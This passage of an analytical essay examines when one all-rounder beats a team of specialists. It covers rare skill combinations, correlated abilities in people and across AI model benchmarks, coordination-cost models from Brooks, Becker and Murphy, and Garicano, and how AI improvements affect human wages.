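The LessWrong writer lsusr made the argument more exact in *Six Specializations Makes You World-Class*. Suppose there are 100 basic skills and eight billion people, spread evenly over all the combinations of n skills. Each pair would then have about 1.6 million people. For larger n, lsusr estimates the number per combination as

8,000,000,000 × n! / 100ⁿ,

where n! is 1 × 2 × … × n, which removes repeats of the same skills in a different order. He concludes that with six random skills "literally nobody in the world is competing with you". He reached six by rounding, however, and his formula gives about 96 people at five skills, six people at six and 0.4 at seven. The number of skills needed to be alone is therefore seven.

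One reader objected that skill boundaries are arbitrary. lsusr says the number of skills a person needs for a unique combination depends only weakly on the number of basic skills, and that with 50 basic skills it would be seven instead of six. An exact count of the combinations gives a bigger difference. A person needs ten skills if there are 50 basic skills, seven if there are 100, and four if there are 1,000. Redrawing the list of basic skills could therefore make someone world-class without their learning anything.

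Another objection is that some people have more skills than others. A person with 50 of the 100 skills has more than 1% of all six-skill combinations, so fewer than a hundred such people would cover the average combination once. lsusr replies that people with so many skills have better things to do than compete for any particular combination. This is plausible, and it means being available can matter as much as being the best.

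The most serious objection is that most combinations of skills have no use. One reader found a list of 12,000 career paths and generously assumed 100,000 useful ones, which would still leave 80,000 people on each if the world's population were divided among them. lsusr answers that existing careers have competition by definition, and that the point is to find new ones. When a reader asked him to name some new combinations, he declined, because ideas invented on the spot tend to sound good but be bad. He thinks people recognise good ideas only after they have learned the skills.

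His own experience is less dramatic than the calculation. He says that of the eight to ten skills he learns, three or four turn out to be useful together. Ten skills contain 120 sets of three and 210 sets of four, so someone who learns widely has many chances to find a useful set. This is a reasonable case for learning a variety of things, and it doesn't require being the only person in the world with a particular set of six.

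### Projects that nobody does

When a useful combination of skills is rare, its rarity hurts everyone who wants the work done. *The Pareto Best and the Curse of Doom* complains about this problem. Its author, Screwtape, often looks for instructions on some practical task and finds only a badly lit video. Good home repair instructions need someone who can both repair a house and write clearly, and he has to hope that someone has both skills.

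The missing skill is often administrative. Banks, car repair shops and circuses all need someone to send invoices, remember deadlines and file finished work. Almost every organisation also needs somebody who knows how to set up a legal entity, but few people learn how. Screwtape suspects that an area lacks project and operations management when many people work in it but all their projects are small, disorganised and inefficient.

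A skill that is easy to learn can still be rare because few people have tried it. If one person in fifty knows enough about each of four such subjects, independently of the others, about 1,300 people in the world know enough about all four. One of them still has to notice a project that combines the subjects and want to do it. But the absence of a project is weak evidence that nobody has the skills for it, since few people may want it or it may cost too much. Good home repair instructions, for example, may be scarce because people who could write them earn more by repairing houses.

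Screwtape offers four remedies and describes the limits of most of them. The first is teamwork. If a project needs graphic design and expert juggling, finding a juggler is much faster than teaching the designer to juggle, but the designer still has to realise that juggling would help.

A second remedy is to accept amateur ability in one of the skills. A brilliant architect who has learned a little about teaching may be one of the best people available for a problem that involves both. But amateur ability isn't always enough. Screwtape would like to see a musical about the space race as good as *Hamilton*, but he is an amateur musician, and no amount of knowledge about the Apollo missions would enable him to write it.

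People can also search harder. To find an acrobat who knows American contract law and can make discoveries in graph theory, Screwtape would start with a list of top mathematicians, look for those who perform in circuses, and ask the remaining people about contracts. Starting with the scarcest skill keeps the list short. Possibly nobody will qualify, or only two people will, and both may be busy with something more important.

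The remaining option is to learn the missing skill. This is most practical when the project needs only a basic level of skill, as in many of Screwtape's examples. Learning enough to send invoices or register a company takes far less time than becoming a professional in a second field, though a person can learn even the basics of only so many subjects.

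## Whether skills are correlated

The one-in-10,000 figure for the card game assumes that its four skills are independent. Psychologists have more than a century of evidence that mental abilities, at least, are positively correlated, so all-rounders may be less rare than premise 2 implies.

### The general factor

In 1904, Charles Spearman observed that people's scores on quite different mental tests were positively correlated. People with strong verbal skills also tend to have better memory and spatial skills, and to work faster. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) cites earlier reviews that put the average correlation between mental tests at about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

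Spearman suggested that one general ability, g, influenced performance on all the tests. Statisticians estimate it as a *general factor*, a dimension that accounts for much of what the tests have in common. This factor typically explains 40 to 50% of the variation in people's scores according to Ilić and Gignac, and 40 to 60% according to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*. These shares follow roughly from the correlations. If n tests all correlate with each other at r, the largest dimension explains (1 + (n − 1)r) / n of the variation, which is close to r when there are many tests. With few tests the share is further above r, and it would be 25% even for four uncorrelated tests.

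The general factor depends little on the choice of tests. If a large group of people take two different and varied sets of tests, the general factors from the two sets rank them in much the same order, according to *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*. The paper calls the cause of the correlations between tests a mystery. A single ability might drive performance on every test. Or any two tests might draw on some of the same basic mental processes, which would make their scores correlate even if no general ability existed. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* describes this second view as largely ignored but hard to dismiss. Either explanation would make all-rounders more common.

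Tables of test correlations often contain low, zero and even negative values, according to *g versus c*. In *Fluid intelligence is related to capacity in memory as well as attention*, fewer than half of the pairs in one set of laboratory tasks had a correlation of 0.1 or more, although the researchers had chosen some of the tasks expecting weak links. Drawing cards and arranging a print run are also less alike than two mental tests are, so a correlation of 0.5 is probably a high guess for the card game.

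### The card game with correlated skills

Suppose that each skill is partly general ability and partly something specific to that skill:

skillᵢ = √r · G + √(1 − r) · Eᵢ

G is the person's general ability and Eᵢ is the part specific to skill i. G and all the Eᵢ are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Any two skills then have a correlation of r, and a person is in the top tenth for a skill if they score above 1.2816.

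Among people with the same general ability g, the four skills are independent, so it is legitimate to multiply. With r at 0.5, someone of average general ability has a 3.5% chance of being in the top tenth for any one skill, and a chance of about 1.5 in a million of being there for all four. Someone two standard deviations above average has a 57% chance for each skill and an 11% chance for all four. Averaging over everybody gives

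P = ∫ Φ((√r · g − 1.2816) / √(1 − r))⁴ φ(g) dg,

where φ is the normal density, Φ is the share of a normal distribution below a given value, and the integral runs over all values of g. For r = 0.5, P is 0.0091. About 9 people in 1,000 would have all four skills, which is 91 times as many as under independence.

| Correlation between each pair of skills | Share in the top tenth for all four |
|---|---|
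| 0 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 2,200 |
| 0.3 | 1 in 350 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 110 |
| 0.7 | 1 in 45 |

Even a correlation of 0.1, which a small study could easily miss, makes the combination more than four times as common. The effect also grows with the number of skills. For eight skills and a correlation of 0.5, the share is 1 in 410 instead of 1 in 100 million.

Correlation between skills changes the practical choice between one person and a team. With a correlation of 0.5, a company with 500 employees would have a 99% chance of employing someone with all four skills, compared with 5% if the skills were uncorrelated. Someone interviewing people at random would need to see 110 on average to find that person, and about 19 to assemble a team with all four skills. The team is still easier to find, but by a factor of six rather than 500. The objection is therefore strong for ordinary projects with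 ordinary standards.

### The tails come apart

Correlation between skills is less helpful for projects that need exceptional people. *Why the tails come apart* (2015) explains why the best person at one thing is seldom the best at another, even when the two are closely related. When a large group of people is plotted by two correlated skills, the points form a tilted ellipse. Its end is rounded, so the point furthest to the right is a little below the highest point. In one of the essay's examples, the baseball pitches that leave the hand fastest are not quite the ones that cross the plate fastest.

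The best of 1,000 people in one skill is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above average. If the correlation with a second skill is 0.5, that person's expected score in the second skill is only 1.6 standard deviations above average, and about 50 of the 1,000 would score higher. Even with a correlation of 0.9, about two people would score higher.

The overlap between skills also shrinks as the threshold rises. In the model above, 32% of the people in the top tenth for one skill are also in the top tenth for another, but only about 5% of those in the top one in a thousand for one skill are in the top one in a thousand for the other. Roughly three people in a million would reach that level in all four skills, or about 22,000 worldwide. If the skills were independent, the expected number worldwide would be less than one. Even with 22,000, a project would have trouble finding and hiring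 one of them. These figures depend on the normal distribution holding far from the average, where there are few people to check it against.

### Weaker correlations among the ablest

Spearman proposed in 1927 that scores on different mental tests correlate less strongly among people with high general ability. If he was right, the ablest people have more uneven abilities than the model implies, and people who combine several top-level skills are rarer.

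*Diminishing returns as a function of the association between within-individual average performance* describes supporting results from 10,535 Irish schoolchildren. Researchers divided them into high and low scorers on a verbal reasoning test, then analysed their scores on seven other tests. One dimension explained 36.2% of the variation among the high scorers and 43.6% among the low scorers. If all pairs of tests were equally correlated, these shares would correspond to correlations of about 0.26 and 0.34. The share was also larger among low scorers when the children were divided by spatial or numerical ability.

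Other studies are less clear. According to *Sources of Artifacts in SLODR Detection*, a meta-analysis found the tendency overall, but only slightly more than half of its studies directly confirmed Spearman's idea, and the effect does not seem strong. Arden and Plomin (2007), in *Scant evidence for Spearman's law of diminishing returns in middle childhood*, tested British twins at ages 7, 9 and 10, with about 800 to 4,000 children in each analysis. One dimension explained more of the variation in scores among the less able children at every age, but the difference was mostly not statistically significant.

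Skills may be less correlated among high scorers for reasons other than ability. *Diminishing returns as a function of disturbance* (Sorjonen and Melin, 2020) showed by simulation that this pattern can appear when illness, low motivation or trouble with the language affects some test-takers more than others. A child who is ill does badly on every test, which raises the correlations among low scorers. Correlations probably do fall somewhat among high scorers, but the case for rare combinations doesn't need this effect. Even without it, the people who are best at one skill would usually not be the best at another.

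### Time budgets and false trade-offs

A reasoning test needs little preparation, but illustration and contract law each take years to learn, and a year spent learning one leaves little time for the other. Learned skills could therefore be less correlated than mental abilities, or even negatively correlated.

Screwtape's model, in which everyone has 100 points to spend on skills, is the extreme version. If people divide the same total among n skills and favour no skill on average, the correlation between any two skills is −1/(n − 1). This is −1 for two skills, −0.25 for five and −0.01 for a hundred. A researcher who measured a hundred skills would find almost no sign of a trade-off, yet nobody in the model could reach professional quality, which takes 50 points, in more than two of them. Correlations are therefore a poor way to detect a shortage of time.

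Screwtape accepts that people differ in their total skill. Someone who learns twice as fast can acquire twice as many skills in the same time, which pushes the correlations between skills back up. He still thinks people who are very dedicated to one skill tend to neglect related ones. Many programmers, for example, are bad at documenting their code or estimating how long a job will take.

Skills can appear to trade off against each other when they don't. *The Pareto Best and the Curse of Doom* mentions a university whose students' mathematical and verbal SAT scores have a strong negative correlation. The university adds the two scores and probably rejects anyone whose total is too low, so students with weak verbal scores get in only if their mathematical scores are strong.

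This effect is large enough to reverse a substantial positive correlation. Suppose the two scores have a correlation of 0.5 among all applicants, and the university takes the tenth with the highest totals. With normally distributed scores, the sum and the difference of a student's scores are independent. Before selection, their variances are 3 and 1 (if each score has a variance of 1). Selection reduces the variance of the sum to about 0.51 and leaves the difference alone. The correlation among admitted students is then

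(0.51 − 1) / (0.51 + 1) = −0.33.

Employers, publishers and investors also select people on some rough total of their abilities. Anyone who studies only successful people may therefore conclude that excellence in one skill makes people worse at another, even when the two skills are positively correlated in the whole population. The terrible presenters Jason Wei mentions may be an example, since they needed other strengths to become top researchers.

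### Are there only four skills?

In *There are only four skills*, Habryka gives close to the strongest form of the objection to premise 2. He runs Lightcone, the organisation behind LessWrong, where most full-time staff have the title "generalist" and may write software one week and fix a toilet the next. They are not supposed to delegate a task they don't know how to do themselves. From watching them learn, he concludes that general intelligence explains most of the differences in performance across a wide range of tasks, followed by conscientiousness. After accounting for these two traits, he sees little difference between people with four years of experience and people with twenty.

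He thinks four skills remain: design (which includes writing and legal argument), technical work, management and physical work. Someone good at one task in a category can become an expert at any other task in it within six months. A smart web designer could match the company's lawyers after three months, but an engineer who has never managed anyone should expect learning to manage to be painful for a year or more.

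If this is right, a combination of talents can only be so rare. Even if the four categories were independent, one person in 10,000 would be in the top tenth for all of them, and a longer list of tasks would not make the necessary talent any rarer. Learning the tasks would still take time, and twenty tasks at six months each would take ten years.

Habryka presents the theory as a wild one, and it rests mainly on his own experience with staff who were presumably hired because they learn quickly. Several readers replied that he underestimates experts. One had founded a sensor company that lost two years and a few million dollars, and then failed, because nobody knew to ask a particular question about the market's requirements. A mechanical engineer wrote that bright newcomers can finish simple projects but don't recognise some of the problems that experts solve. Habryka agrees that research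 mathematics takes longer than six months. His theory is more plausible for competent work than for the best work, where correlated abilities make the most difference to the card-game calculation.

### Correlations across AI models

AI models' scores on different benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks, are usually more strongly correlated than people's skills are. Ilić and Gignac examined 591 language models on 12 tests and found an average correlation of 0.73, with a general factor that explained 66% of the variation. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two tests of coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

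In more recent analyses, too, one dimension explains most of the variation in benchmark scores. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used a July 2026 snapshot of a public leaderboard. Among the 96 model configurations with scores on all 12 benchmarks, the average rank correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, and one dimension explained 79% of the variation. One dimension explained 75% of the variation for 156 models on ten benchmarks in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), and almost 70% in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026).

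The share was lower, at about half, in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which covers a varied set of benchmarks and estimates missing scores. A weaker second dimension separated models good at operating computers and completing office tasks from models good at vision and advanced mathematics. The models at the computer-use end were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence "Claudiness". This dimension was only borderline significant, but it fits Anthropic's known emphasis on coding agents.

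Zhu also tested whether dimensions beyond the first improve predictions. He predicted each model's score on benchmarks that resemble paid work from its scores on the other benchmarks. A simple average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation, and a version with three dimensions explained 81%. The gain was small but statistically clear with the linear methods that predicted best, although it reversed with methods based on decision trees. A model's average score therefore gives a buyer most, but not all, of the information available from the leaderboard.

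Tests designed for people reveal larger gaps. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 54 openly available models text versions of 13 psychological tasks. The models got 75% right when repeating nine digits in order, compared with 33% for people. They got 61% right when repeating three digits backwards, compared with 96% for people. The digits stayed visible to the models, so the first result doesn't show that they have better memory. The second result is more informative, because almost anyone who can repeat nine digits can reverse three. These models were fairly small, with at most 141 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training), and the strongest current systems might do much better.

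### Why models differ from people

A high correlation between skills across models is partly a result of comparing old models with new ones. If researchers tested children aged 6 to 16 together, spelling and long jump would be strongly correlated, because older children are better at both. Krakauer (2026) argues in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that the same is true of AI, because early models are bad at everything and late ones are good at everything. Developers also train their models on overlapping text and aim for high scores on the same well-known benchmarks, which could produce correlations without any shared ability.

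Several researchers have tried to remove these influences. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, adjusted scores on 19 tasks for the number of parameters in each model. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, which is about the same as between mental tests in people. Zhu adjusted for release date instead. The first factor's share of the benchmarks' common variation fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the estimate was so uncertain that the true change could be zero.

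Krakauer found that one dimension explained 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and early 2024, and 64% among later models, including those trained to reason at length. He takes this as a sign of growing specialisation. But the later group had only four models, which is too few to show a trend. With four models, one dimension must explain at least a third of the variation even if the scores are random.

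More reliable tests explain another part of the gap between the average correlations for models and people. The tests in Ilić and Gignac's study had a median of 300 questions and a reliability of 0.97, whereas Ilić and Gignac put the reliability of typical human subtests at 0.75 to 0.80 in practice. Random error lowers correlations, and correcting for it by dividing by the reliability raises the human average from about 0.48 to 0.60, but the models' average only from 0.73 to 0.75.

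Skills also look more closely connected in these analyses than they are across AI systems as a whole, because the analyses leave out specialists. Epoch's includes only models with scores on at least eight benchmarks, and Zhu's has a similar rule. A program that plays Go or predicts protein shapes has no scores on these benchmarks. Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialised model can score low on its general index and still be very capable in its own field.

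Even a perfect measurement of the correlation between skills would not reveal its cause, because benchmark scores would look much the same under both explanations Epoch describes. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, each skill needs separate work, and models improve at many things together because customers want them to and developers pay for it. Epoch counts the second dimension as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's work on coding agents had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data also suggests a contingent world.

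The correlation between skills determines how many people have a given combination, and so how hard it is to hire one of them. An AI developer needs to produce only one model with the combination and can then run as many copies as it has computers for. Rarity is therefore much less of an obstacle for AI, and the cost of adding each skill matters more. In a deep world, a model that is strong in three of the card game's skills would already have much of the fourth. In a contingent world, its developer would have to build the fourth almost from scratch.

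## How coordination costs limit a team of specialists

An employer who can't find one person with every skill a job needs, or a developer who can't build one system with them all, can use a team of specialists instead. Under Premise 3, the team then incurs a coordination cost. The more the team gains from specialising, the more of that cost it can bear.

### Why specialisation pays

Learning a skill takes about the same time however much someone uses it afterwards. Suppose each of the card game's four skills takes two months to learn, and the four jobs involve equal amounts of work. In a year, an all-rounder spends eight months learning and four working, while a specialist spends two months learning and ten working. Four specialists therefore do 40 months of skilled work, compared with 16 for four all-rounders.

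Nobody in this example has special talent. Becker and Murphy (1994), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, also assume that all workers start identical and become different through what they learn. They grant that people differ at birth but think learned differences matter far more. For example, a surgeon gets more practice at surgery than a doctor who operates occasionally, and has more reason to study it.

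Their model has no point at which someone has learned enough. Output on a task is proportional to

L^θ × W,

where L is the time spent learning the task, W is the time spent doing it, and θ is how strongly learning raises output per hour. Take θ as 0.5. An all-rounder with three months for each of four tasks does best by learning for one month and working for two, which gives √1 × 2 = 2 units. A specialist with twelve months for one task does best by learning for four and working for eight, which gives √4 × 8 = 16. Four all-rounders therefore produce 8 units of each task in a year, and four specialists produce 16. Everyone spends four months learning, but a specialist puts all four into one skill and then uses it for eight months instead of two.

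In general, if n people divide the tasks equally, output per person grows in proportion to n^θ. This is a weakest-link model because every task has to be done and the least productive one sets the output. If there were no coordination costs, everybody in the market would join a single team and each learn one tiny part of the work.

### What a team pays

Several different problems count as coordination costs:

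- Communication takes time. The card game's designer has to tell the artist how much text each card will have, and the artist has to listen.
- People have to wait for each other. The printer can't start until the art is finished, and adding a second printer doesn't help.
- People misunderstand each other. Two specialists can each do good work and still produce parts that don't fit.
- Team members want different things. If 25 people share the proceeds equally, someone whose extra effort earns the team $100 gets $4 of it, which is a reason to do less. And because every task is necessary, a member can hold out for more money once the others have done their part.
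- Nobody may know whose expertise is relevant. Becker and Murphy use this to explain why most paediatricians don't specialise in one childhood disease. Parents often don't know what is wrong with their child, so they would have to visit several specialists. Liver disease and cancer are exceptions, because they take so much knowledge to detect and treat.

These costs have different remedies. A contract can reduce conflicts of interest, but it won't help parents decide which doctor to see. One integrated agent would avoid some of these costs more than others. It would still have to finish the art before printing the cards, and it could do other work in the meantime only if there was any.

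### Brooks's count of channels

In *The Mythical Man-Month*, Brooks (1975) draws on managing the development of OS/360, an IBM operating system that came out late and cost several times the estimate. He argues that large programming projects have different problems from small ones because of the division of labour, and that they most need to protect the unity of the design.

People and months are interchangeable, he says, only when workers don't need to communicate, as in picking cotton. Otherwise each new worker adds two kinds of effort. Someone has to explain the technology, the goals and the plan to every newcomer, so the cost of training grows in proportion to the number of workers. Coordination grows faster. If every worker's part must be coordinated with every other part, the number of channels is

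n(n − 1) / 2.

Two people have one channel, three have 3, ten have 45 and 25 have 300. Meetings of three or more people add to this.

In *The Mythical Man-Month*, Brooks describes a project that should take three people four months. The first month's work takes two months, which leaves nine person-months of work and two months to do it in. The manager adds two people. One of the original three spends the next month training them, so only two people make progress, and seven person-months remain for five people. That would take another 1.4 months without further delays, but the manager also has to redivide the work among five people, which wastes some of the work already done and lengthens the testing. Brooks expects the project to finish as late as if nobody had joined. He generalises this to the rule that adding people to a late software project makes it later, though he admits that he is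 "oversimplifying outrageously".

A hierarchy reduces the number of communication channels. Suppose one director has four managers, each with four workers. These 21 people have 20 channels if everyone talks only to their own boss and subordinates, compared with 210 if everyone talks to everyone. But a message between workers in different groups now passes through three other people. If each of them passes on 90% of what matters, only 73% arrives. A hierarchy therefore works best when the project divides into parts that have little to do with each other.

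Brooks also warns against arguing for small teams from newspaper reports of two programmers in a garage outdoing a large team, because the two groups usually make different things. A program that other people can run, repair and extend costs at least three times as much as one that works for its author, and making it fit into a larger system triples the cost again. These figures are his rules of thumb, not measurements, but a fair comparison between one agent and a team should require the same finished product from both.

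### The best size for a team

Becker and Murphy combine the gain from specialisation with the cost of coordination. If B(n) is output per member in a team of n specialists and C(n) is the coordination cost per member, each member's net output is

y = B(n) − C(n).

It is highest where the two slopes are equal:

B′(n) = C′(n).

A team should keep growing, and dividing its work more finely, until one more specialist adds as much to each member's costs as to each member's output. This size maximizes each member's output minus costs only if, as the team grows, the cost added by one more specialist rises relative to the output added.

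Suppose B is n^0.5, as in the example with θ at 0.5, and C is 0.1n. The slopes of B and C are equal when 0.5/√n = 0.1, so √n is 5 and the best team has 25 people. If C falls to 0.05n, √n is 10 and the best team has 100 people.

| Team size | Output per member before costs | Net output if the cost is 0.1n | Net output if the cost is 0.05n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
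| 16 | 4 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| 25 | 5 | 2.5 | 3.75 |
| 36 | 6 | 2.4 | 4.2 |
| 100 | 10 | 0 | 5 |

The best team has 25 people and uses half its output on coordination. When coordination becomes easier, the best team is four times as large, so each member's coordination cost rises from 2.5 to 5, and the team still uses half its output this way. A team that uses much of its output on coordination may therefore be well organised.

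Suppose a single agent could do every task as well as the 25 specialists do theirs, without spending more time on learning than each of them does. It would produce 5, twice the team's net output per member. If coordination costs then halved, the agent would lose this advantage even though its own output hadn't changed, because the new team of 100 would also produce 5 per member after those costs.

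These numbers depend on the shape of the curves. Becker and Murphy use the more general form

y = K · n^θ − λ · n^β,

where K is productivity, λ is the level of coordination costs, and β, which must be larger than θ, is how fast those costs grow. The best size is then

n* = (θK / βλ)^(1/(β − θ)).

The illustration sets β to 1, which fits Brooks's count, in which each member of a team of n has n − 1 channels. If the cost per member grew with the square of the team's size, halving that cost would increase the best size by only 59%. If channels were the only cost, a hierarchy would remove the limit, because it has fewer than one channel per member at any size. But real hierarchies also cause delays, distort messages and take up managers' time.

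### Coordination or the size of the market?

Adam Smith thought that specialisation depends mainly on the size of the market. A village, for example, may not have enough sick children to keep even one liver specialist busy. Becker and Murphy agree that market size can limit specialisation, but only when the best team would need more people than the market has. In the illustration above, a market of 60 people would limit the team at the lower coordination cost but not at the higher one.

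Becker and Murphy claim that coordination costs usually limit specialisation more than the size of the market does. A large city has many paediatricians, copy editors and translators with almost the same skills. If the size of the market were the main limit, these people could divide their field further until each had their own speciality. In Adam Smith's pin factory, one man draws out the wire, another straightens it and another cuts it. England had several pin factories, and Becker and Murphy ask why they didn't merge and specialise more. Historians could learn more about a few years by studying nothing else, but they would then need to consult the historians of the years before and after.

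People sometimes avoid coordination costs by learning the second skill themselves. Economists and lawyers can work together on a legal question, but a growing number of people take advanced degrees in both subjects. Joint degrees are rarer in health economics, which Becker and Murphy attribute to the much greater investment that a medical degree requires. This is close to a direct comparison between a team and an integrated agent, and the result depends on how much investment the second skill requires.

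Becker and Murphy's evidence for their claim about markets is only suggestive. Specialists may be more common in cities because the market is larger or because they can meet more easily, and Becker and Murphy accept that most of the examples could fit either explanation. They also don't measure coordination costs, and if any obstacle to merging two pin factories counts as one, their claim is hard to refute.

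In their model, general knowledge also makes it more worthwhile to learn the details of a task, so as knowledge grows, teams get larger and people specialise more. This is a difficulty for the view that integrated agents will outperform teams of specialists. Probably no more than 15% of doctors were specialists in the nineteenth century, compared with over 75% in the United States by the time Becker and Murphy wrote. They conclude that jacks-of-all-trades are less useful in advanced economies. In the illustration, doubling K has the same effect as halving the coordination cost, and the best team size again grows from 25 to 100.

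But this result assumes that coordination costs stay the same when people become more productive. If coordination uses up working time, an hour in a meeting loses twice as much output when everyone is twice as productive, so the best team size doesn't change. Growing knowledge may still encourage specialisation, simply because no one can learn it all.

### Passing hard problems upward

Becker and Murphy put every obstacle to coordination into one cost function, while Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, concentrates on the difficulty of finding someone who can solve a given problem. In his model, production workers learn to solve the easiest or most common problems and pass the others to specialised problem solvers. Workers who try a problem and fail can pass it on without diagnosing it or knowing who understands it.

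Suppose each worker meets one problem a day and can solve 60% of them. An expert could solve 90%, including all those the workers can solve, and needs a quarter of a day to answer a question. Ten workers ask four questions a day, as many as one expert can answer. Together the eleven people solve nine problems a day. Eleven workers without an expert would solve 6.6. Eleven experts working separately would solve 9.9, which is 10% more than the mixed team, but all eleven would need an expert's training.

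The problems that workers pass on are harder than average, so the expert solves only 30 of every 40, or 75%, instead of the usual 90%. The arrangement is worthwhile only because answering a question takes less time than doing the whole job, which lets the expert solve three problems a day instead of 0.9.

If communication becomes faster and answers take an eighth of a day, one expert can support 20 workers. Workers also have less reason to learn things themselves. Suppose learning to deal with one kind of problem takes 20 hours, and asking about it takes an hour of people's time each time. Learning is worthwhile if the problem will come up more than 20 times. If asking takes only half an hour, the threshold rises to 40, so workers learn less and rely on the expert more. Faster learning has the opposite effect. If learning takes ten hours and asking still takes one, the threshold falls to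 ten. If both times halve, the threshold stays at 20, and workers have no reason to change how much they learn.

A later model, in *Organization and inequality in a knowledge economy* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2006), lets people differ in skill. Less skilled workers then learn and earn relatively less than they would if everyone worked alone, because they can pass hard problems to others. Easier learning and easier communication have opposite effects on wages in this model too. In *Knowledge-based Hierarchies*, a review of this literature, Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg say that the first empirical studies have confirmed many of the theory's main implications, though they helped develop the theory themselves.

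### When a problem needs two kinds of knowledge

In Garicano's hierarchy the expert knows everything the worker knows and more, but specialists in different skills can each solve problems that the others cannot. *The Turing Valley* (Ide and Talamàs, 2024, revised July 2026) extends the model to such specialists by giving each problem two difficulties, one for each kind of knowledge. An agent solves a problem only if it knows enough of both. The paper is about people working with AI systems that are stronger than they are in one kind of knowledge and weaker in the other, but the same equations describe two human specialists or two AI models.

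Ide and Talamàs (2026) mainly study how improvements in AI affect people's wages. The answer depends partly on whether an agent who helps another has to solve the whole problem alone, which wastes the other agent's partial solution, or can supply only the missing part. In an earlier version of *The Turing Valley*, they call communication *additive* in the first case and *superadditive* in the second.

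The difference can be large. Suppose the two difficulties are independent, and each is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. Suppose also that an AI has knowledge of 0.9 and 0.3, and a person has 0.3 and 0.9.

| Who tries the problem | Share of problems solved |
|---|---|
| Either specialist alone | 0.9 × 0.3 = 27% |
| All-rounder with 0.6 in both | 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% |
| Both specialists, if the helper must solve the whole problem | 27% + 27% − 9% = 45% |
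| Both specialists, if the helper can supply the missing part | 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% |
| Integrated agent with 0.9 in both | 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% |

(The 9% is the share that both specialists can solve, which would otherwise count twice.)

An integrated agent would need 0.67 in both kinds of knowledge to match a pair of specialists who cannot combine partial solutions, and 0.9 in both to match a pair who combine them perfectly. It would also save time, because it would make only 100 attempts at 100 problems. The pair would make 173 if the AI tried every problem first and passed the ones it failed to the other specialist.

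Ide and Talamàs use this distinction to work out how AI improvements affect wages. In their model, AI systems are plentiful and human time is scarce, so a person's wage equals the success rate on the problems the AI passes on. When the AI improves at what it already does well, this wage always rises, because the AI now solves some problems that would have wasted the person's time. If the two can combine partial solutions, they also solve some new problems together.

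The effect of an improvement in the AI's weak area depends on whether the AI and the person can combine partial solutions. If they can, the improvement always lowers the person's wage, because the AI takes over only problems that the person was helping to solve. If they cannot, the AI also takes over problems that neither could solve before, and the wage can rise. In one of Ide and Talamàs's examples, both can solve 10 of 100 problems, only the AI can solve 30, only the person can solve 20, and neither can solve 40. The AI passes on 60, and the person solves a third of them. Suppose the AI then learns to solve 24 of the 40 that neither could solve and 8 of the person's 20. It now passes on only 28, of which the person solves 12, or 43%, so the person is needed for fewer problems but is more likely to solve each one.

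This result depends on how the difficulties are related. If they are independent and the AI goes first, an improvement in its weak area always lowers the person's success rate. With the knowledge levels in the table, raising the AI's weaker score from 0.3 to 0.6 reduces the rate from 25% to 20% when partial solutions are wasted. For the wage to rise, the improvement has to remove a larger proportion of the problems the person can't solve than of those they can. Ide and Talamàs prove that this can happen but don't estimate how often it does.

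The kind of AI that is best for workers also depends on whether partial solutions can be combined. If they cannot, and people are weak enough in one area, the earlier version of the paper finds that wages are highest when AI is as good as possible at everything. If they can, and people are strong enough in one area, wages are highest when AI is perfect in the other area and as weak as possible in theirs. Ide and Talamàs quote the mathematician Terence Tao, who says that current AI tools have been bad at producing partial progress. If he is right, the case where partial solutions cannot be combined may be closer to present conditions. Helpers then need some knowledge of every part of a problem, so even a person who works with a strong specialist has a reason to become more of an all-rounder.

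### When both costs fall

A technology such as AI may make it easier to share information, which lowers coordination costs and so helps teams of specialists. It may also make skills easier to acquire, which can help all-rounders.

In the earlier example, each of four skills takes two months of the year to learn. If a team loses 40% of its output to coordination, each specialist contributes the equivalent of six months of work, compared with four for an all-rounder. If learning becomes four times as fast, an all-rounder spends two months learning and works for ten. A specialist works for 11.5 months but contributes only 6.9 after coordination losses, well below the all-rounder's ten. If coordination losses also fall to a quarter of their earlier level, or 10%, each specialist contributes 10.35 months, slightly more than an all-rounder.

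The result reverses if the team originally loses 55% of its output. The team then starts ahead, 4.5 months to 4, but trails 9.9 to 10 after the same two improvements. Theory alone therefore isn't enough to predict whether a technology that lowers both costs will favour teams or integrated agents. In both versions of the example, though, the two end up less than 4% apart.

Skill also has to level off for faster learning to close the gap between all-rounders and specialists. In Becker and Murphy's model, where more learning always helps, faster learning improves everyone by the same proportion, so it doesn't narrow the gap. Faster learning therefore helps all-rounders most in work where people can soon become good enough, such as sending invoices or setting up a payment page, and less in work where the best specialist keeps improving for decades.

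## Individuals and teams compared in science, invention and creative work

In economic models, either teams or all-rounders can do better, depending on how much teams lose to coordination. Scientists, inventors and artists leave public records of who worked with whom and how the work turned out, so researchers can compare teams and all-rounders directly. The main difficulty is *selection*. People who work in teams may differ from people who work alone, and people who master several fields may be more able to begin with, so a difference in results could come from the people rather than how they divide the work.

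### The growth of teams

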